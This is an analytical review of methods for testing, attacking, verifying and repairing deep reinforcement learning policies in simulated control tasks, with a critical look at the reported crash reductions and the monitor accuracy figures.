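In adversarial evaluation, a policy's measured robustness depends on how thoroughly it is attacked. An attacker has to be trained separately for each policy, and its success depends heavily on its settings, so one weak attacker can make a fragile policy look robust. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three families of learned attack on simulated robots and reports the lowest reward from any of them. It uses far more attackers than earlier evaluations, which used 30, 50 or 216.

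Even so, the reported scores may be slightly too high. The researchers tested candidate agents against 40 attackers, dropped the poor ones, ran the full evaluation on the rest and reported whichever did best under attack. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate an agent's performance. Testing the chosen agent against new attackers would correct for this. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), results are also hard to compare across studies because researchers use their own attack code and test procedures. The paper offers a common library that measures each policy at several strengths of disturbance and with several random seeds.

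Robust training exposes the agent to disturbances while it learns. Their strength is hard to choose because errors build up over an episode. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that attacks of fixed strength tend to be either too destructive or too mild. Their method adjusts the attack in each state so that the agent can still achieve a fraction α of the gap between worst-case and normal reward. If an agent could earn 100 undisturbed and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.5 means that a reward of 60 must still be possible. Like a solvable start in fuzzing, this keeps the agent out of hopeless situations, from which it would learn little. Policies trained with intermediate values of α coped with a wide range of disturbances and still did well without any.

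Advis, the method in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), estimates worst-case performance from the episodes that ordinary training collects, then trains the agent to improve it. It achieved the highest worst-case rewards on the benchmarks tested. The evidence for its robustness, as for any robust training method, comes from the attacks used to test the agent after training.

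Only formal verification can rule failures out. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides it into two kinds. Step-wise verification proves that the policy never picks a forbidden action for any input in a given range, such as "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. It doesn't need a model of the environment, but a policy that passes at every step can still crash because small errors add up. Multi-step verification covers whole trajectories, which requires a model of how the environment responds and takes much more computation.

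Both require a lot of computation. Even the step-wise problem is NP-hard for common networks, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. Most practical tools therefore calculate a simple region that is sure to contain every possible result but may be too large.

MountainCar shows why the extra room matters. Suppose a tester wants to prove that the hand-written rule gets stuck from every start between −0.5245 and −0.5235. After one step, cars from the left end are moving right at up to 0.0000068, and cars from the right end are moving left at up to 0.0000007, so the cars are closer together. But a method that stores one range for position and another for velocity doesn't record which velocity belongs to which car. It must include the possibility that a car at the left end is moving left, so its range of positions grows.

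By step 15, the stored ranges include speeds above the rule's cut-off of 0.0001, though no car from these starts actually exceeds about 0.00008, so the proof fails even though the claim is true. Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces makes the calculation more precise but takes more computation.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that, for the same reason, a policy that fails verification isn't necessarily unsafe. Verification also doesn't usually give a failure rate. ProVe, a tool that Mazouni and colleagues describe in their 2023 review, reports the percentage of the input range in which the policy breaks a rule, but an input that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

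### Early repairs on ACAS Xu

The first results from retraining on failures were encouraging. In 2022, MDPFuzz's developers took 13,600 frames from crash sequences of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and labelled them by hand with the actions that would have avoided the collisions. They added an equal number of frames from random sequences, trained the networks further and ran MDPFuzz again. The number of crashes fell by 79%, from 139 to 29.

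He et al. (2024) followed the same procedure with crashes found by CureFuzz. CureFuzz then found 55 crashes in the repaired networks, which He et al. report as a 73% reduction. That implies about 204 crashes before the repair, but CureFuzz had averaged 268 on the original networks, which would make the reduction about 80%.

Both studies used the same fuzzer to generate the retraining data and to test the retrained agent. As the example with the two regions shows, the number of failures the fuzzer finds can fall while the agent gets worse elsewhere. MDPFuzz also reports a check on 3,000 ordinary starts that had not led to crashes. The average reward there barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74, but an average can hide a few new failures.

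The ACAS Xu networks were also unusually easy to repair because they learn from labelled examples, so a person could supply the right answers. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has no such labels, and nobody could write down the correct movement of each of a walking robot's joints at every step.

### Retraining a walking robot on its crashes

Kang and colleagues carried out a stricter test in 2026, on BipedalWalker. They ruled out MountainCar because an agent could easily overfit to it, and CARLA because the training would have taken more than a month. Their procedure was:

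1. Run each of the six testing methods for 12 hours and record the crashes.
2. Break the episodes into transitions, each of which records one step: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended.
3. Fill a store with 10,000 transitions from crashes and 90,000 from the agent's original training.
4. Update the network 50,000 times from this store, with no new episodes. Each crash transition is ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one.
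5. Test the new agent for another 12 hours, from the same seeds.

With this weighting, about 53% of the training examples come from crashes (100,000 / (100,000 + 90,000)). The agent can learn from these examples that an action led to a fall, but not which action would have kept it upright.

The changes to the network were also very small. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10⁻⁷. Adam, a common training method, usually moves each weight by about the learning rate per update, so 50,000 updates with Adam would move any one weight by only about 0.005.

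The table shows the results when the same method supplied the crashes and tested the new agent. The last two columns come from a separate set of 1,000 random starts, from which the original agent failed 16 times. "New failures" are starts where the original agent had succeeded.

| Source of crashes | Crashes before | Crashes after | Change | Failures from 1,000 starts | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
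| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 0.0% | 17 | 13 |
| GMT | 773 | 664 | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity | 2,418 | 1,414 | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |

The last two columns are more informative than the reductions. Across the six agents, retraining fixed between 10 and 14 of the 16 original failures but created between 9 and 20 new ones. After retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes, the agent failed from 13 starts, four of them original failures and nine new. The agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes had two original failures left and 14 new ones.

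A set of 1,000 starts is too small to rank the six agents. Retraining on data from random testing made the biggest change, causing 20 new failures and fixing 10. If new failures and fixes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 10% of the time.

### Testing the repair with another fuzzer

Kang and colleagues then tested each of the six retrained agents with all six methods. Each row below is one agent, and each column gives the change in the number of crashes one method found. A plus sign means more crashes.

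| Retrained on crashes from | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | GMT | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| GMT | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
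| Quality-diversity | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

The number of crashes rose in 12 of 30 cases when the retrained agents were tested with a different method. The agent that improved most in the first table, which was retrained on crashes found by quality-diversity search, had 15.1% more crashes under random testing and 30.7% more under MDPFuzz.

The random-testing column matters most to a developer because those tests begin from ordinary situations. Three of the six agents got worse on this measure. The agent retrained on CureFuzz's crashes did worst, with 6,502 crashes, up from 4,399. Kang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the fuzzer that supplied the data, and suggest that very unusual crashes pull the policy away from ordinary situations. The second explanation fits better, because the agent didn't improve against CureFuzz either.

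However, the count may have stayed at 804 simply because CureFuzz had reached a ceiling, as it apparently did in the main comparison. Such a ceiling would hide most changes in the agent. CureFuzz's counts stayed between 785 and 804 for all six agents, including those that did much better or worse under random testing.

The quality-diversity column is misleading in another way, because a large drop in this fuzzer's crash count can accompany a higher failure rate. After retraining, five of the six agents had at least 41% fewer crashes by this measure, including the one that had 47.8% more under random testing. The fuzzer searches for varied behaviour, so retraining that changes how the robot walks may also change which starts the fuzzer keeps.

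Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the crash count under all six methods. Kang and colleagues report reductions of 17.5% to 79.5%, but their table shows 2.0% to 79.5%. Several of these reductions are weak evidence. CureFuzz's 2.0% could reflect its ceiling, and SeqDivFuzz's 11.8% is a difference of ten crashes. MDPFuzz's 6.7% is smaller than the 9.1% by which its counts typically varied between runs in the main comparison. The 17.5% reduction under random testing is the most convincing, because those counts had varied by less than 1% between runs.

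Kang and colleagues think SeqDivFuzz's data worked well because the fuzzer discards repetitive crashes. It may also have worked well because SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes. Filling a store of 10,000 transitions from so few takes about 118 transitions per crash, so the data must include long stretches of walking before the fall. MDPFuzz found 8,952 crashes, and if its 10,000 transitions came evenly from them, each crash would supply only about one. A fair comparison would use the same number of crashes from each method and the same share of each episode.

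The two measures of ordinary failures also give conflicting results. With random testing's data, failures from the 1,000 starts rose from 16 to 26, but the 12-hour count fell by 8.1%. With GMT's data, failures from the 1,000 starts fell from 16 to 13, but the 12-hour count rose by 27.6%. Kang and colleagues don't report how many episodes each 12-hour run completed. An agent that walks for longer before falling completes fewer tests in that time, so its crash count can fall even if its failure rate doesn't. They also don't estimate how much the results would vary if they repeated the retraining.

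### Showing the agent what to do instead

Crash data records the agent's mistakes but not how to avoid them. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, supply the missing part with a search. They reuse the earlier method for Super Mario Bros., in which a search finds one way through the level and a fuzzer varies it to produce many others. The successful runs serve as demonstrations. A repair goes like this:

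1. Test the agent from dangerous states, replacing 1% of its actions with random ones.
2. For each state where it fails, collect the parts of the demonstrations that pass nearby.
3. Run the unrepaired agent to collect examples of its normal behaviour.
4. Train on a mixture of the two. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to half, so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly.
5. Let the agent play 5,000 more episodes while it continues to learn from both.
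6. Test again. If it still fails, add the new failures and repeat.

During training, the network reduces a combined error

J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J_DQ and J_n measure the error in the agent's reward predictions over one step and over ten. J_L2 keeps the weights small. J_E applies only to demonstrations and pushes the value of the demonstrated action above those of the other actions. For repairs, Tappler and colleagues usually set λ₂ to 0.1 instead of 1 to limit how much the demonstrations changed the policy.

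They also included a control that the ACAS Xu and BipedalWalker experiments lacked. Some agents trained for another 15,000 episodes, the same number that the fuzzing and two rounds of repair used in total. If extra training alone were enough, these agents should have improved too.

On Level 3 of the game, extra training didn't make the agent safer. One round of repair reduced its failures in the safety tests to nearly zero, but its reward stayed low because it now died at a point the tests didn't cover. After Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations near that point, a second round raised the reward and kept the failures low.

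Both extra training and the first round of repair made the agent less safe on Level 4. The repair fixed most of the failures it targeted but caused others elsewhere in the level. Rerunning only the original failing cases at that point would have made the repair look successful. The second round removed most of the new failures, and only one test case still failed, in three of the five runs.

The repair also clearly improved results in a grid world with lava, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The text gives the share of failed tests as 0.16 before the repair and 0.0062 after it, a 96% reduction. But the chart's axis ends at 0.03, so the first figure was probably 0.016, which would make the reduction about 61%. Extra training again didn't help.

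The safety tests and the demonstrations come from the same search, so they cover similar parts of the task. Testing from random starts or with another fuzzer would be a more independent check. The comparison with extra training is still better evidence than a count before and after, since it shows that the demonstrations helped in a way that extra training alone did not.

### Starting training episodes from bug states

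In 2025, Eniser and colleagues tried starting some later training episodes from states where tests had found the agent doing worse than it should. The agent has to find a better response by trial and error, so the method needs neither labels nor demonstrations.

Before training, a fuzzer builds a pool of paired states, one easier than the other. After every 2% of training, the test oracle checks the pool and adds any bug states to a list. A state that appears in several checks goes on the list several times, so training starts from it more often. The probability of starting from the list is

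p* = α(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all the rewards by the largest. If three episodes earn 8, 10 and 9, the scaled rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, and Δ is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. With α = 0.5, the next episode starts from a bug state with probability 0.425. When rewards fluctuate more, the agent gets more practice from ordinary starts.

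Eniser and colleagues ran ordinary and guided training five times on each of six tasks and compared policies with similar rewards:

| Task | Effect on the number of bug states |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | Clear reduction |
| Highway | Clear reduction |
| Dynamic Obstacle | Slight reduction |
| Go To Object | Slight reduction among the best policies |
| Intersection | Mixed |
| BipedalWalker | Mixed |

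Guided training also produced high-reward policies slightly less often. Eniser and colleagues suggest that on a hard task such as BipedalWalker, the agent forgets how to handle ordinary starts while it trains on bug states, and then has to relearn how. When there are only a few bug states, as in Go To Object, the agent can overfit to them. The researchers reduced α to 0.35 for that task because higher values could lower the reward from ordinary starts.

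These results have the same weakness as the early repairs. The researchers counted bugs in the same pool that supplied the extra starting states for training, so the agent may have learned to handle those states without improving on similar ones. Counting bugs in a second pool that training never used would show whether the improvement extends to other states.

### Repair without retraining

All these methods adjust a network whose weights affect its behaviour everywhere, so a repair in one place can cause a failure in another. Kresse and colleagues avoid this with ReachECO, which changes only selected parts of a controller. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each.

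The program calculates, step by step, every state that the system might reach. If any of them is dangerous, the program searches for a different action that would avoid it. If no such action exists because the mistake came earlier, the program goes back one step and tries again. It then changes the action in the cells concerned and rechecks the controller from the earliest affected step.

A repair of this kind could change a single cell of the MountainCar rule and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. When the car is almost motionless near the valley floor, the action would be "accelerate right" instead of "engine off".

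Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers on three benchmarks. When the program succeeds, it proves that the new controller is safe from every start in the given set, which fuzzing cannot do. But the proof requires a reliable model of how the system moves, and the tasks are much simpler than driving in CARLA. An ordinary neural network also has no separate cells to change, so a developer would have to train a suitable controller from scratch.

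### Predicting crashes

A developer can also use recorded crashes to train a monitor, a program that watches the agent and warns before it fails. Kang and colleagues did this for BipedalWalker. For each testing method, they built a set of 3,000 examples, 30% of them from crashes. Each example contained the robot's observations and actions over 25 steps. They trained a neural network to tell the crash examples from the rest, then tested it on crashes from the same method and from the other five methods.

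The monitor was between 93.2% and 100% accurate and raised false alarms on at most 5.16% of the successful episodes. The good results across methods suggest that crashes from different fuzzers have a lot in common. They also make it less likely that the monitor had just memorised near-copies of the same crash.

A monitor can have high accuracy and still miss many crashes, because only 30% of the test examples were crashes. The monitor trained on crashes from random testing had an accuracy of 93.17% on CureFuzz's examples and a false-alarm rate of only 0.24%. Nearly all its errors must therefore have been missed crashes, amounting to about 22% of the crashes in the test.

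The monitor's task is much easier than giving a useful warning because of how the steps were chosen. Each crash example is the last 25 steps before the crash, while each success example is 25 steps from a random point in a successful episode. By the last few steps before a crash, the robot may already be tipping over, so the monitor may mostly be recognising a fall in progress. That would also explain why the monitor works across fuzzers, since robots that start to fall for different reasons can end up in similar positions.

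In MountainCar, such a warning can come too late. If the hand-written rule gets stuck at the bottom of the valley, the last 25 steps of the run are steps 176 to 200. A monitor could easily detect the motionless car in those steps, but the car could no longer reach the flag in time after around step 80.

False alarms would also be more of a problem in use, where crashes are rare and the monitor has to keep checking. A 300-step episode contains 12 separate stretches of 25 steps. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch would trigger a warning in about 2.8% of successful episodes. The original agent crashed in only 1.6% of episodes, so most warnings would be false even if the monitor caught every crash.

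A more informative experiment would use examples that end 25, 50 or 100 steps before the crash and measure how quickly accuracy drops. It should also compare the monitor with a simple rule, such as a warning whenever the robot's body tilts past a fixed angle. If that rule did almost as well on the last 25 steps, the monitor would have learned little about what leads to a fall.
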